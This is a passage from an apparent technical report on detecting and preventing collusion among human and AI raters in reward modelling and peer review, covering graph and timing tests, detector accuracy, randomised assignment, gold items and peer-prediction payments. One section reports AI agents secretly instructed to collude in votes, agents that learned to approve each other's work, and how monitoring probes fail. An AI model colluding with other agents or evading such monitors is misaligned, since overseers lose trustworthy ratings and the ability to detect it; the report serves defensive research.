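| Number of reviewers | Size of the group relative to the largest group found |
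| Number of products | Number of targets relative to the group with the most |

By default, the first four count equally toward the collusion score. If a large group has a low score, the method also searches it for smaller groups whose members gave similar ratings at similar times, because a few colluders can be hidden among honest customers who happened to rate the same products.

Allahbakhsh and colleagues tested the method on Amazon ratings collected in 2006. They picked 20 groups at random and asked experts to examine the scores and written reviews. The experts judged seven groups collusive. With the threshold at 0.4, the method had precision and recall of 71%, which corresponds to flagging seven groups, five of them correctly. The result is encouraging, but the experts' verdicts could be wrong, a single different verdict would change either figure by 14 percentage points, and the researchers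 chose the threshold using the same 20 groups.

The measure of similar scores is also flawed because it uses the cosine of the angle between two lists of ratings, which ignores their overall level. A reviewer who gives three products 5, 5 and 5 and another who gives them 1, 1 and 1 get a perfect similarity of 1. Good-or-bad votes avoid this problem if the organiser records good as +1 and bad as −1, because the cosine then equals the share of agreements minus the share of disagreements.

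Bicliques are weaker evidence of collusion in reward modelling than on Amazon. Amazon's customers choose what to rate, so a group that keeps rating the same obscure products stands out. Paid raters are usually assigned their work by the organiser, and ten raters who get the same batch of 50 outputs form a perfect biclique even if they aren't colluding. The organiser would have to disregard the overlap created by the assignment and look only at how the raters voted on those outputs.

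### Checking the timing

When raters' votes suggest collusion, close timing can support the suspicion. Suppose two honest raters vote on the same ten outputs, each at random times over a 30-day period. Their votes on a given output have about a 0.3% chance of falling within an hour of each other. The chance of this happening on three or more of the ten outputs is about 3 in a million.

If the organiser sends everyone the outputs in the morning and each output gets its votes within the same eight-hour day, the chance that two raters vote close together in time on a single output rises to 23%. They then do so on three or more outputs out of ten 43% of the time. So the comparison has to use other raters who received the same work at the same time. For AI raters, the timing mostly reflects when the organiser's software called them and may contain no information about collusion.

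The order of votes can be more useful than the gap between them. If A is returning B's favours, A's votes on B's work should depend on how B has just voted on A's. For example, A might approve 18 of 20 of B's outputs after B's approvals but only 9 of 20 after B's rejections. That is a difference of three standard errors, assuming the two sets of outputs are equally good. The eBay sellers who retaliated against bad ratings showed this pattern. This test matches the definition of collusion more closely than the other checks do, but it works only if raters can see or infer one another's votes.

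### Removing a group and recounting

*Detecting Collusion in Peer Review* (Rabinovitz, Gonen and colleagues, August 2026) presents a method for measuring how much a suspected group changes the result. The idea comes from the Vickrey–Clarke–Groves (VCG) auction, in which the organiser measures each bidder's influence by working out what would have happened without that bidder. The method deletes all the group's reviews and then applies three tests.

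**Promotion.** The first test compares how many of the group's own papers the conference accepts with and without the group's reviews. If a conference accepts 859 papers, and 12 of the group's papers get in with its reviews but only 7 without them, the effect is (12 − 7) / 859, or about 0.6% of the places.

The second test measures suppression. It calculates how much the average score of each outsider's paper rises when the group's reviews are removed, then adds up these changes.

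**Variance.** The third test, which needs no deletion, measures how much reviewers disagree about the group's own papers, because a mix of inflated and honest scores should be unusually spread out.

To decide whether a result is unusual, the method repeats the calculation for 200 random groups of the same size. It flags the suspected group if at most one random group has a result at least as large. For randomly chosen honest reviewers, this keeps the false-alarm rate of each test to at most 1%. But real suspects are rarely chosen at random. Reviewers from one research community may honestly like each other's topics, and raters from one vendor may likewise be lenient without colluding. Comparing them with random groups does not protect them from being wrongly flagged.

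#### Eight kinds of behaviour

Rabinovitz and colleagues tested the method on two sets of reviews. The first came from the 2021 ICLR conference and had 2,594 papers and 10,022 reviews. Reviewers' identities were secret, so the researchers treated each paper as belonging to one reviewer and assigned the reviews at random. The second came from DeepThought, a voluntary experiment with 172 submissions and 136 reviewers whose identities and assignments were known. The researchers assumed this set contained no collusion because nothing was at stake.

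They then changed the scores of a chosen group and made its members 2.5 times as likely as usual to review one another's papers. They simulated seven strategies for collusion, plus a control with none.

| Strategy | Scores for members' papers | Scores for outsiders' papers |
|---|---|---|
| Full coordination | 80–100% of the maximum | 30–40% of the maximum |
| Promotion only | 80–100% of the maximum | Honest |
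| Suppression only | Honest | 30–40% of the maximum |
| Mild bias | Raised by 10% of the maximum | Lowered by 10% of the maximum |
| Stronger mild bias | Raised by 20% of the maximum | Lowered by 20% of the maximum |
| Occasional | Full coordination half of the time, otherwise honest | Full coordination half of the time, otherwise honest |
| Borderline | Mediocre papers raised to 80% | Strong papers lowered to 40%, except the very best |

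On the ICLR data, the suppression test caught nearly all groups of about 20 that marked outsiders down. The promotion test needed groups of about 50. The variance test needed at least 80 members, and even then it detected only full coordination and promotion. Together, the three tests reliably detected groups of around 20. On the smaller DeepThought data, the combination caught most strategies when groups had about 25 members, or 18% of the reviewers.

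The promotion test also detected groups that only marked outsiders down, because lowering rivals' scores helps more of the group's own papers get accepted. The suppression test never detected groups that only promoted their members. The variance test failed completely on the DeepThought data because colluders soon made up most of the reviewers of their own papers, leaving few honest scores to differ from theirs.

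The figure of 20 makes these results look more reassuring about mutual inflation than they are. Under the simulation's settings, a group of 20 at ICLR writes about 77 reviews, and only one or two of them are of a fellow member's paper. Nearly all the evidence therefore comes from reviews that mark outsiders down. A small group that only inflates its own members' scores leaves very little to detect, though it also gains little unless its members manage to review one another more often.

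All three tests lose their power when colluders approach half of the reviewers, because the group then sets the norm from which others deviate.

#### Searching without a suspect

The three tests need a suspected group, and a conference with thousands of reviewers has too many possible groups to test. Rabinovitz and colleagues narrow the search by assuming that colluders have something in common. They use a language model to turn each reviewer's research keywords and institutions into a list of numbers, then sort 6,385 ICLR reviewers into 79 clusters of people with similar profiles.

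For each test, the method starts with the ten most suspicious clusters and repeatedly adds a reviewer from the same or a nearby cluster, or removes one, whichever raises the group's score most. A penalty on group size makes it less likely to add reviewers who aren't colluding. The method keeps the best group from each of the three tests. The organiser can then look at everyone who appears in at least one of these groups, or only at those who appear in two or more.

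In trials with a hidden, fully coordinated group, the broad list contained about 80% of the colluders, and the narrow list only about 20%. For larger groups, about 55% of the people on the broad list were colluders, compared with over 90% on the narrow list. The broad list had about 150 names even when the group was small, so with 30 colluders, at least 120 of the people on it were innocent.

Because the search examines so many groups, its final check is stricter. It compares the group the search found with the most extreme of 79 random groups, does this 200 times, and requires a significant result on at least two of the three tests. The broad list passed every time once the hidden group had about 30 members, but the narrow list needed about 120. With no collusion in the data, neither list was significant.

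Having several colluding groups at once did little harm to detection unless they made up most of the reviewers. When the researchers split 150 colluders into separate groups, detection depended mainly on the size of the largest group, and the broad list still contained 40–80% of the colluders.

The trials favoured the search because the researchers drew each hidden group from reviewers with similar profiles, and the method assumes that colluders have similar profiles. Strangers who meet online to trade bids may not fit this assumption so well. In reward modelling, the equivalent of a profile would be a rater's vendor, location, language and joining date, or an AI rater's developer and base model.

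An organiser could apply the same idea to a reward model by training it without the suspected group's votes and checking how far the scores of the group's outputs fall. Comparing the result with 200 random groups would take 200 more training runs. This would require a lot of compute with a large language model, but a logistic regression on fixed features of the text would train quickly enough for a first check. Unlike a count of accepted papers, this test would also measure whether the group's votes have led the model to give higher scores to a shared phrase or style.

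### Reweighting voters by their record

Instead of naming a group, an organiser can give less weight to raters whose votes rarely match the consensus. Allahbakhsh and Ignjatovic (2012), in *Rating through Voting*, treat each product as an election in which the possible scores are the candidates. The method starts with a plain count of votes and then repeats two calculations:

1. Each voter's trust is the sum of the credibility of every option that the voter chose.
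2. Each option's credibility is the sum of its supporters' trust, raised to the power α and then scaled so that the squared credibilities in each election add up to 1.

With α = 2, a voter with twice the trust has four times the influence. Voters who usually agree with the community gain influence, which makes their choices more credible. The process settles within a few dozen rounds.

In one example, 60 voters take part in seven elections with eight options each. Fifteen are honest. The other 45 vote at random in the first six elections, then all back the same option in the seventh. A plain count gives their option a credibility of 0.95 and the honest voters' choice 0.32. After 16 rounds, their option falls to 0.28 and the honest voters' choice rises to 0.96.

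Allahbakhsh and Ignjatovic also added false votes to MovieLens film ratings to raise the scores of poor films and lower those of good ones. Majority scores failed almost immediately. Under the pair's own method, the scores of poor films hardly moved and those of good films changed by about one point, even when there were twice as many false votes as real ones.

The method can't protect against a group that earns trust by voting honestly for a long time, or against one that dominates most of the elections, because honest voters then lose their influence. Allahbakhsh and Ignjatovic note that the method becomes less robust as the number of options falls, because random voters then match the consensus more often.

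This last weakness is serious for good-or-bad votes. Suppose the same 15 honest voters, facing the same 45 colluders, all agree in every election. With eight options, a random vote matches theirs one time in eight, and the honest voters' choice leads the final election after one round. With two options, a random vote matches theirs half the time, so the colluders gain almost as much trust as the honest voters. The colluders' option then wins with a credibility of about 0.9, against 0.45 for the honest voters' option.

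More elections don't solve the problem, because however many honest votes come first, an honest voter ends up with only about 1.9 times the influence of a colluder. To outvote a colluding group three times the size of the honest one, each honest voter would need more than three times a colluder's influence. The method could still help against smaller groups, but its most impressive result depends on having many options.

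### What good-or-bad votes leave out

Most of these methods work on good-or-bad votes, although several become weaker.

| Method | With good-or-bad votes |
|---|---|
| Dawid–Skene | Works, and needs only two rates per rater |
| Excess agreement | Works, but needs more shared outputs |
| Returned favours | Works, but extreme generosity is harder to recognise |
| Bicliques and dense subgraphs | Work, because they depend mainly on who rated what or whom |
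| Timing and order of votes | Unaffected |
| Removing a group and recounting | Works, with good rates in place of average scores |
| Iterative reweighting | Much weaker against large groups |
| Variance of scores | Adds nothing to the good rate |

Excess agreement needs more data because honest raters match so often by chance. If independent raters agree at rate A and a pair colludes on a share H of its outputs, the excess reaches three standard errors after roughly

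9A / [H²(1 − A)]

shared outputs. With H = 30% and a good rate of 80% on every output, A is 68% and the test needs about 210 shared outputs. On a five-point scale where independent raters give the same score 30% of the time, about 43 would be enough, as long as the colluders copy each other's exact scores.

The variance test fails for a simpler reason, which is that the variance of good-or-bad votes from a fixed number of raters depends only on how many votes are good. Suppose first that raters score outputs out of 5. Three honest raters give a weak output 2, 2 and 3, and two colluders give it 5s. Another output gets 3, 3, 3, 4 and 4 from honest raters. Both average 3.4, but the variance is 2.3 for the first and 0.3 for the second, so the inflated output stands out. If the same raters had voted good or bad, each output might have got two good votes out of five, and the variance would have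 been 0.3 for both.

With good-or-bad ratings, a colluder can't show mild bias by raising a score by a tenth, but can vote good on an ally's borderline outputs and honestly on everything else. The only evidence is then how often the colluder votes good on borderline outputs from the same people.

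## How far detection can be trusted

Colluding pairs are usually rare, so even a good detector can flag more honest raters than colluding ones. An organiser therefore needs to know what share of flagged raters are colluding before deciding what to do about them.

### When most accusations are wrong

Suppose 1% of rater pairs collude, and a detector flags 80% of them but also 5% of honest pairs. Among 10,000 pairs, it flags 80 of the 100 that collude and 495 of the 9,900 that don't. Only 14% of the 575 flagged pairs are colluding.

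Recall is the share of colluding pairs that the detector catches, here 80%. Precision is the share of accusations that are correct, here 14%. The F1 score combines them as 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall), which gives 0.24. Plain accuracy would be misleading, because this detector classifies about 95% of pairs correctly, while one that never accused anybody would classify about 99% correctly.

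AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) is the probability that a randomly chosen colluding pair gets a more suspicious score than a randomly chosen honest pair, so it does not depend on where the threshold is set. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1. If the scores of colluding and honest pairs follow bell curves of the same width, the detector in the example has an AUROC of 0.96. This is high, but AUROC does not account for how rare collusion is.

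The table shows the same detector at three thresholds.

| False-alarm rate | Colluding pairs caught, of 100 | Honest pairs accused, of 9,900 | Precision | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 80 | 495 | 14% | 0.24 |
| 1% | 56 | 99 | 36% | 0.44 |
| 0.1% | 27 | 10 | 73% | 0.40 |

False alarms about pairs also add up for each rater. About 142 raters form 10,000 pairs, and each rater belongs to 141 of them. At a 5% false-alarm rate, an honest rater can expect about seven false flags. If the flags are independent, excluding everyone in a flagged pair would remove almost all honest raters at that rate, 76% at a 1% rate, and 13% at 0.1%.

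A second test can help a lot if it is independent of the first. A flag from this detector multiplies the odds of collusion by 0.80 / 0.05 = 16, which raises them from 1:99 to 16:99. A flag from an equally good, independent test raises them to 256:99, a probability of 72%. But tests on the same votes are rarely independent. Two raters with the same taste may agree with each other and approve each other's work unusually often, so their shared taste could trigger both tests without any collusion.

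### Detectors against disguised collusion

Xing and Brian ran four kinds of detector on their simulated conference. They made 5% of reviewers collude and set each detector to flag at most 5% of honest reviewers. The highest F1 against any form of collusion was 0.322, from a detector that looks for reviewers who bid on each other's papers. It caught 23% of the colluders, and 53% of the reviewers it flagged were colluding. Against the most elaborate collusion, the best F1 was 0.216. Flagging 5% of reviewers at random would have given an F1 of 0.05.

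When false accusations do serious harm, the detector with the higher F1 score can be the worse choice. The detector that scored 0.216 caught 26% of the elaborate colluders, but 81% of its flags were wrong. Another scored 0.127 because it caught only 7% of them, yet it flagged no honest reviewers. A conference that meant to punish flagged reviewers would do better with the second detector, if its precision held up outside the simulation.

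Raising the limit on false alarms from 5% to 10% helped against simple deals, increasing the best F1 to between 0.55 and 0.57. About 6.8% of honest reviewers had exchanged bids with another author by chance, so the detector could flag everyone with such an exchange only if the limit was at least 6.8%. An F1 of 0.57 is still modest, because a detector could reach it by catching every colluder while six in ten of its accusations were wrong. Against the most elaborate collusion, the best F1 was no higher than 0.228 at any limit up to 20%.

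These results probably understate how well detectors would do against ordinary colluders, because the simulated colluders always chose their best response. Xing and Brian also tested each detector by itself, and a combination might do better. But the honest reviewers were simulated too, and false alarms could be more common among real ones.

Jecmen, Shah and colleagues (2024) had earlier reached a similar conclusion in *On the Detection of Reviewer-Author Collusion Rings From Paper Bidding*. They planted colluding groups in real bids from a 2021 AI conference and in a larger synthetic dataset. They then tried several algorithms that search for unusually dense groups, including one that had found fake followers on Twitter and one designed for fake product reviews.

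When ten colluders bid on all of one another's papers, the best algorithm's list overlapped with the true group by only 31% on average. Overlap is the number of people in both the list and the true group divided by the number in at least one of them, so a list of ten names with five correct would score about 33%. Some algorithms reliably found large, dense groups but missed some smaller groups that were denser than any honest group of the same size. The number of colluders isn't given in advance, so an algorithm has to weigh a small, dense group against larger, looser groups of honest people.

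*A Dataset on Malicious Paper Bidding in Peer Review* (Jecmen, Yoon and colleagues, 2022) uses bids made by people instead of planted bids. Students at Carnegie Mellon University bid on 28 invented papers, first honestly and then with instructions to get assigned to their partners' papers. When bidders were ranked from most to least suspicious, one simple detector placed the colluders around the 25th percentile, where chance would place them at the 50th. The other two detectors did no better than chance.

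One of those two, a detector of mutual bids, did very well against most strategies when the researchers simulated a scaled-up version with 5,000 reviewers. This seems to conflict with Xing and Brian's results, perhaps because the two teams simulated honest reviewers differently. In the scaled-up version, honest reviewers bid at random within seven broad topics, so they rarely bid on each other's papers. Xing and Brian gave their reviewers narrower interests, which made mutual bids common. If that explains the conflict, a detector's measured quality depends heavily on how realistic the honest reviewers in the test are.

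### Testing what a detector has learned

A detector can also do well on a test by using information that has little to do with collusion. *What Do Collusion Probes Read?* (Mohsin and Rahman, 2026) reports several such problems in tests of probes, small classifiers that read an AI model's activations (the numbers it computes while writing).

In one experiment, three to eight AI agents discussed a case for four rounds and then voted between two options. In 1,000 meetings, some agents had secret instructions to push the option the evidence did not support. Another 1,900 meetings involved no collusion, although some were designed to resemble it.

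The researchers counted an attempt as successful if every colluder voted for the chosen option. A rule that only checked for such votes reached an AUROC of 0.990 after the vote but detected nothing before it. Two AI judges that read the public discussion scored 0.97 after the vote and 0.67 before it.

Mohsin and Rahman then added agents who received the same secret instructions but refused to follow them. A probe trained by a published method could not tell the colluders from the refusers (AUROC 0.46). A reconstruction of another published detector flagged 88% of colluders and 85% of refusers. Both detectors had mostly learned to recognise the instructions, which only the colluders had received in earlier tests.

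Including refusers among the honest training examples seemed to fix this, raising the probe's AUROC to 1.00. But the refusers' prompts contained a note that they had declined. When the researchers removed the instructions and private messages from the text the model was reading, the AUROC fell to 0.61. Part of the drop may have come from giving the probe unfamiliar input.

A different probe, trained on agents who had all received the same instructions and chosen freely whether to follow them, still had an AUROC of 0.73 after the same removal. The choice itself therefore seems to leave a weak trace. At a 1% false-alarm rate, the best version of this probe caught 45% of attempts. If one meeting in a hundred involved collusion, about 31% of its alarms would be correct.

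The experiment also shows that a detector with a high AUROC can still raise too many false alarms to be useful. In one test, the researchers trained the secret goal into some agents' weights instead of stating it in their instructions. The probe trained with refusers separated these agents from honest ones with an AUROC of 0.995. But the threshold that had given 1% false alarms in the main experiment flagged 21% of meetings in one honest comparison group and 28% in another. If one meeting in a hundred involved collusion, a 21% false alarm rate would mean that fewer than 5% of alarms were correct.

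Mohsin and Rahman recommend nine controls for testing collusion detectors. The right-hand column below adapts them to detectors that read good-or-bad votes.

| Control | Equivalent for a table of votes |
|---|---|
| Test before the outcome is known, on failed attempts as well as successful ones | Include colluding groups whose outputs gained little, and don't choose test cases by their inflated good rates |
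| Include agents who received the instructions and refused | Include raters who had the chance to trade votes but voted honestly |
| Remove the instructions and test again | Hide each rater's vendor, language and joining date and test again |
| Compare agents with the same prompt who chose differently | Compare raters with the same pay, guidelines and workload |
| Try a baseline that uses only surface features, such as message length | Check whether leniency and the number of votes work just as well |
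| Measure how much the best reader of the public discussion could find | Estimate how much any test could find, given how few outputs most pairs share |
| Include a goal that no instruction mentions | Include collusion that grew out of incentives, not only scripted collusion |
| Report recall at 1% and 0.1% false alarms, with margins of error | Do the same, using thousands of honest pairs |
| Recalibrate for new wordings and tasks | Reset the threshold for each new question, vendor or type of output |

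Four surface features, including message length and speaking order, separated colluders from ordinary agents with an AUROC of 0.883, which makes them an important baseline for judging detectors. The same features separated colluders from refusers with an AUROC of only 0.542. There is also a limit to what any reader could find, because in 57% of attempts no colluder argued publicly for the chosen option before the vote. A classifier given every agent's public position in every round caught only 5% of attempts at a 1% false-alarm rate.

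Most of the collusion in this experiment came from instructions. When Mohsin and Rahman applied their probe to records of the game in which Alice and Bob learned to approve each other's work, it did no better than chance. A classifier that counted words reached 0.89, because those agents openly discussed what they were doing. Probes also need access to a model's activations, so an organiser can't use them on human raters or on AI models run by another company.

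### Honest groups that resemble colluders

Specialists often look like a colluding group because they choose the same work. In the 2021 conference bids, Jecmen and colleagues found groups of five reviewers who had bid on up to 80% of the group's own papers. The researchers treated everyone in the data as honest, since reviewers could opt out and colluders probably would have. They also had to reconstruct each paper's authorship from declared conflicts of interest, so the exact figure is uncertain.

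Longer loops of favours seem to appear even more often among honest reviewers. In Xing and Brian's simulation, 18% of honest reviewers belonged to a loop of up to four people who had each bid on the next one's paper. The earlier calculation that loops of three almost never arise by chance used a much stricter standard for each link. It also assumed that raters are independent, but reviewers who work on the same subject are not.

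A shared language can create the same pattern among paid raters. Suppose only eight raters on a project read Catalan. They judge every Catalan output, so any two of them share far more outputs than a typical pair. If they all find formal phrasing stilted, they will vote bad on the same outputs for a reason that a model fitted mostly to English votes may not capture. Removing the group and recounting wouldn't help, because the Catalan outputs would have no votes left.

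The organiser can compare the 28 pairs within the group. If one pair agrees far more often than the other 27, the shared language doesn't explain the difference. If all 28 agree equally often, shared taste and collusion among all eight are both likely explanations. The organiser can't tell which it is from the votes alone, and therefore needs a Catalan reader from outside the group.

AI raters can make the same mistakes so often that, among people, the pattern would look like copying. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, when two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 42% of the time on one set of questions, compared with 13% for random choices. On another set the figure was 60%, and one closely related pair reached 97%. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that got a question wrong picked the same wrong option 87% of the time on average.

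Random choice is therefore the wrong baseline for judging agreement between AI raters. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) instead estimates, for each question, how often other models that get it wrong choose the same answer. If nearly all of them choose the same wrong option, it is not unusual for two models to agree on it.

Comparing raters' mistakes gives the organiser less evidence of collusion when votes are only good or bad. Each output has only one possible wrong vote, so two raters who are both wrong about it always match. The organiser can only check whether they are wrong on the same outputs more often than expected from other raters' mistakes.

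### Evidence from outside the votes

Two raters who approve nearly all of each other's borderline outputs may have agreed to do so, or they may just like the same kind of writing. If both explanations predict the same votes, collecting more votes won't show which is right. The organiser has to find or create a situation in which the explanations predict different things.

The simplest way to check whether a rater favours someone is to have independent raters judge the same outputs without knowing who wrote them. Suppose A approved 19 of B's 20 outputs. If independent raters approve about 18, B's work is probably good, which would be enough to explain A's votes. If they approve only 11, A was unusually generous. The independent raters should include people who share A's language or speciality but have no connection to B, to show whether A's generosity is normal among such people.

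Gold items, whose correct ratings the organiser already knows, help rule out poor judgement. If A correctly rejects gold items with the same faults as B's outputs, A can evidently recognise those faults. But A might still have been careless when rating B's work, so gold items don't prove that A meant to help B.

For AI raters, the organiser can directly test whether A's votes depend on B's by running A again on B's outputs, with no memory of earlier votes and no author's name. If A still approves the same bad outputs, the cause is probably shared error. If A now rejects them, its earlier votes depended on the history or the name. The test needs several runs both with and without this information, because a model can give different answers to the same prompt. A person can't forget earlier votes, but the organiser can hide the author's name and see whether the person's votes change.

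Even a vote that clearly depends on who the author is doesn't prove that the rater and author had an agreement. The rater may admire the author or want to avoid an argument. An admission, payments between the two, or messages arranging to trade votes would be much stronger evidence. The reward model needs protection from false votes whatever the motive, but an accusation against a person should depend on the motive.

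### Matching the response to the evidence

A single flag is a good enough reason to reduce the influence of a pair's votes on each other's work. Let c be the probability, judged from everything except the vote in question, that the two raters always vote good on each other's outputs. Let s be the predicted chance that an honest rater would vote good on this output. The probability that a good vote was honest is then

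(1 − c)s / [c + (1 − c)s].

In training, the vote should raise the output's score with only this fraction of its usual weight. If c is 14%, a good vote on a fairly good output with s = 0.6 gets 79% of the normal weight, and one on a poor output with s = 0.1 gets 38%. A bad vote on the partner's work keeps its full weight, since a colluder would not have cast it. The organiser can also stop assigning the two raters to each other's outputs. An honest pair loses very little from either step, and neither requires accusing them of collusion.

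Re-rating is the natural next step, but checking five outputs from each of the 575 flagged pairs in the opening example, with three independent votes on each, would take 8,625 votes. The organiser could begin with the outputs that the reward model scores highest, because mistakes there do the most damage.

If independent raters contradicted the pair's votes in 70% of colluding pairs and 10% of honest ones, about 56 colluding pairs and 50 honest pairs would remain under suspicion. That would justify replacing the disputed votes with the independent ones and asking the raters to explain their reasons, but not dismissing anyone, since nearly half of the suspected pairs would be honest.

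If a rater's votes also change when the author's name is hidden, the organiser has good reason to discard all the rater's votes on the partner's work and retrain the reward model without them. The rater's votes on other people's outputs may still be honest and useful, unless the rater has been marking down the partner's rivals.

The organiser should exclude a person from the project only with evidence that they agreed to collude or kept casting false votes after a warning, and should give them a chance to answer that evidence. Jecmen and colleagues urge conferences to investigate thoroughly by hand before acting against suspected colluders, because a false accusation can ruin a career. Paid raters can lose their income the same way. An AI rater has no career at stake, so the organiser can replace it on weaker evidence, but a new copy of the same model would probably make the same mistakes.

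## Collecting and combining votes so that collusion gains little

Detectors flag too many honest raters as colluders to be a project's main defence. Arranging the work so that colluders gain little from false votes is a better one. An organiser can do this at every stage, from assigning outputs to training the model, but each safeguard has a drawback, and most fail once the colluding group is large enough.

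### Deciding who rates what

The cleanest arrangement is to hire raters who write none of the outputs, because they then can't trade good ratings with each other. When raters do write outputs, as peer reviewers and AI agents do, the organiser can make it hard for them to rate their allies' work.

Random assignment limits collusion well if every rater can judge every output. When the organiser draws three raters from 1,000 for each output, a given ally has a 0.3% chance of rating it. In the earlier peer-review example, a bid cost 2 and an inflated review was worth 100. With those numbers and handwritten reviews, a partner who values the next favour at 85% of its full value should stop trading favours once fewer than about 5% of bids succeed.

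Only some raters can judge legal, medical or Catalan outputs, so the organiser has to balance expertise against unpredictability. Jecmen, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *Mitigating Manipulation in Peer Review via Randomized Reviewer Assignments*, treated this trade-off in peer review as an optimisation problem. Each pair of reviewer and paper has a match score, and the organiser limits the probability of each pairing. The algorithm finds the probabilities that give the highest expected total score within those limits, then randomly draws an assignment according to those probabilities. The limits hold however a reviewer manipulates bids or a profile.

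On data reconstructed from the 2018 ICLR conference, limiting the probability of each reviewer-paper pairing to 50% kept 90.8% of the best possible total match score. Xing and Brian report that randomised assignment lowers match quality by 5–15%. Match scores are based on bids and text similarity, so they measure how well reviewers seem to fit their papers, and the quality of the reviews may fall by more or less than the scores do.

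A 50% limit does little against a large group. If five allies each have a 50% chance of reviewing a paper, they fill an average of 2.5 of its three places. With a 10% limit, they fill an average of at most 0.5. The organiser can also forbid two people from the same institution or region from judging the same paper. Jecmen and colleagues could add a rule like this and still keep over 90% of the best score. The calculation is fast if every reviewer belongs to exactly one institution or region, but intractable for arbitrary restrictions on pairs.

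*A One-Size-Fits-All Approach to Improving Randomness in Paper Assignment* (2023) describes other benefits of randomisation. Organisers can use the resulting reviews to estimate how well a different way of matching reviewers to papers would have worked, and authors find it harder to infer who reviewed their papers. The second benefit supports blind rating, in which raters don't see who wrote an output, authors don't see who voted on it, and nobody sees other votes before casting their own. Blind rating takes almost no extra work, but colluders can still recognise one another's outputs by an agreed phrase.

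The organiser can also stop people from rating anyone who rates them, but a ring of three, like the loops described earlier, gets around this ban. Xing and Brian point out that banning rings up to a given length still allows longer ones, and that banning longer rings takes a lot of resources.

The organiser can stop rings of raters from trading favours by listing all the raters in a fixed order and letting each one rate only people further down the list. This rules out half of all possible pairings, and the people at the top need outside raters because nobody above them can judge their work. The order has to stay the same from batch to batch, or raters could return favours from an earlier batch.

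### Gold items and second opinions

Gold items quickly expose a rater who approves everything. If honest raters wrongly approve 20% of bad outputs, an honest rater has a 0.03% chance of approving five bad gold items in a row. But a colluder who votes honestly on strangers' work will pass these tests. To catch favours, some bad gold items have to look like an ally's work, perhaps by including a phrase that the ally's outputs share. It is only fair to tell raters beforehand that the project uses disguised tests.

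Raters can find the gold items by comparing which items they were given. Suppose 1,000 raters each judge 60 of 20,000 ordinary outputs, plus 5 gold items from a pool of 100. Two raters share 0.12 ordinary outputs and 0.25 gold items on average, so about two thirds of the items they have in common are gold. The organiser can hide the gold items better by replacing them often and by giving some ordinary outputs to many raters, which the leniency correction needs anyway. In this example, about 8% of all votes go to gold items, whose quality the organiser already knows, and experts have to settle the correct ratings for these items first.

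Independent re-rating, in which the organiser sends randomly chosen outputs to fresh raters, does not depend on keeping such a secret. In the peer-review example, trading favours stopped being worthwhile when the chance of detection reached 7.7% for handwritten reviews and 14% for machine-assisted ones. If a fresh panel exposes 70% of false votes, the organiser has to re-rate 11% of the outputs to reach the first level and 20% to reach the second.

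These shares assume a penalty worth five inflated reviews. A penalty that large is hard to justify when the only evidence is one contradicted vote. If the penalty is worth only one inflated review, the organiser has to re-rate 55% of the outputs in the handwritten case and nearly all of them in the machine-assisted case. Random checks with mild penalties are therefore more useful for correcting the data than for deterring collusion.

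### Paying for honest votes

Bonuses for agreement give raters a reason to vote alike. Peer prediction is a more careful version that pays raters according to how well their vote predicts someone else's vote on the same item. It works without known correct answers because a rater's own view of an item is evidence of how others will see it.

In *Mechanisms for Making Crowds Truthful*, Jurca and Faltings (2009) give the example of customers who rate a plumber good or bad. Good plumbers satisfy 90% of customers, bad ones satisfy 15%, and 80% of plumbers are good. A satisfied customer should therefore expect an 87% chance that the next customer will be satisfied, while a dissatisfied customer should expect a 39% chance.

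Each customer gets \$1.54 if they and another customer both vote good, \$2.62 if both vote bad, and nothing if they disagree. If the other customer is honest, the expected payments are as follows.

| What the customer saw | Pay for voting good | Pay for voting bad |
|---|---|---|
| Good work | \$1.34 | \$0.34 |
| Bad work | \$0.60 | \$1.60 |

An honest vote earns a dollar more in both cases. The two payments must differ because bad votes are rarer. If 95% of plumbers were good and both kinds of match paid the same, even a dissatisfied customer would earn more by voting good, since the next customer would still be satisfied 67% of the time. Raters have the same incentive to vote good when most outputs are good.

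#### Why everyone may still vote good

If every customer always votes good, each gets \$1.54, compared with an average of \$1.41 for honest voting, and nobody has to check the work. No customer gains by breaking the agreement, because a lone bad vote would match no one else's. Always voting bad is just as stable and pays \$2.62. Jurca and Faltings had shown earlier that every payment rule for good-or-bad votes has this problem if it compares each vote with only one other.

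The solution is to compare each vote with at least three others and reward a nearly unanimous result instead of a unanimous one. Jurca and Faltings prove that this takes at least four raters. To encourage honesty, a bad vote has to pay well at some number of good votes among the other raters, and a good vote has to pay well at some higher number. To stop everyone from voting the same way, neither number can be one at which the other raters all agree. Three other raters leave two possible numbers, one and two, but two other raters leave only the number one, and the scheme needs two different numbers.

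For the plumber, their formula gives these payments, in dollars.

| Own vote | None of the other three vote good | One does | Two do | All three do |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bad | 0 | 12.37 | 0 | a few cents |
| Good | a few cents | 0 | 6.29 | 0 |

If everyone votes good, they all get nothing, and anyone who switches to bad gets a few cents, so each rater has a reason to break the agreement. Honest raters now earn about \$1.82 on average, which makes this protection about 30% more expensive than the simple scheme. Under a weaker version, "everyone says good" is still stable but pays slightly less than honesty. By the same equations, this version costs only about \$1.30, less than the simple scheme, because three comparison votes are more informative than one.

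Colluders who can take different roles are harder to stop. With the payments in the table, three raters can always vote good while the fourth always votes bad. The three get \$6.29 each and the fourth gets almost nothing, but if they take turns being the fourth, they average about \$4.70 each. Jurca and Faltings prove that when all raters can coordinate different roles in advance, no payment rule makes honesty the only stable outcome. They also show that a slightly different rule, which pays a few cents for unanimity, does so if at least one of the four raters is honest and the others can't compensate one another.

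If all the raters can discuss an item after seeing it and before voting, no payment rule can make honesty strictly better than dishonesty. Once rater A knows how the others will vote, the pay for each of A's possible votes is fixed, whatever A saw. The organiser therefore has to keep raters from discussing outputs before they vote, which is difficult if they share a group chat.

Jurca and Faltings also tried to make honesty the best choice whatever the colluders do. This is impossible if more than half of the raters collude. In 5,000 randomly generated problems, protection cost almost nothing when less than a third of the raters colluded, but the cost rose steeply after that. When one person controls several accounts, one honest vote from someone else is enough in theory, although the payments can be too large to be practical.

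All these results assume that raters know the relevant probabilities and that nobody gains more from a false vote than the payments were designed to offset. If a false vote is worth \$50 to a rater, the plumber payments have to be 50 times larger. Preventing everyone from voting the same way also requires at least four votes per output, and projects such as HelpSteer2 collected only three.

#### How verified answers help

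The organiser can sometimes compare a rater's vote with a trusted person's vote instead of a colleague's. Under the simple plumber scheme, if the colleagues always vote good, at least 61% of the comparisons must use trusted votes for a dissatisfied customer to gain by voting bad.

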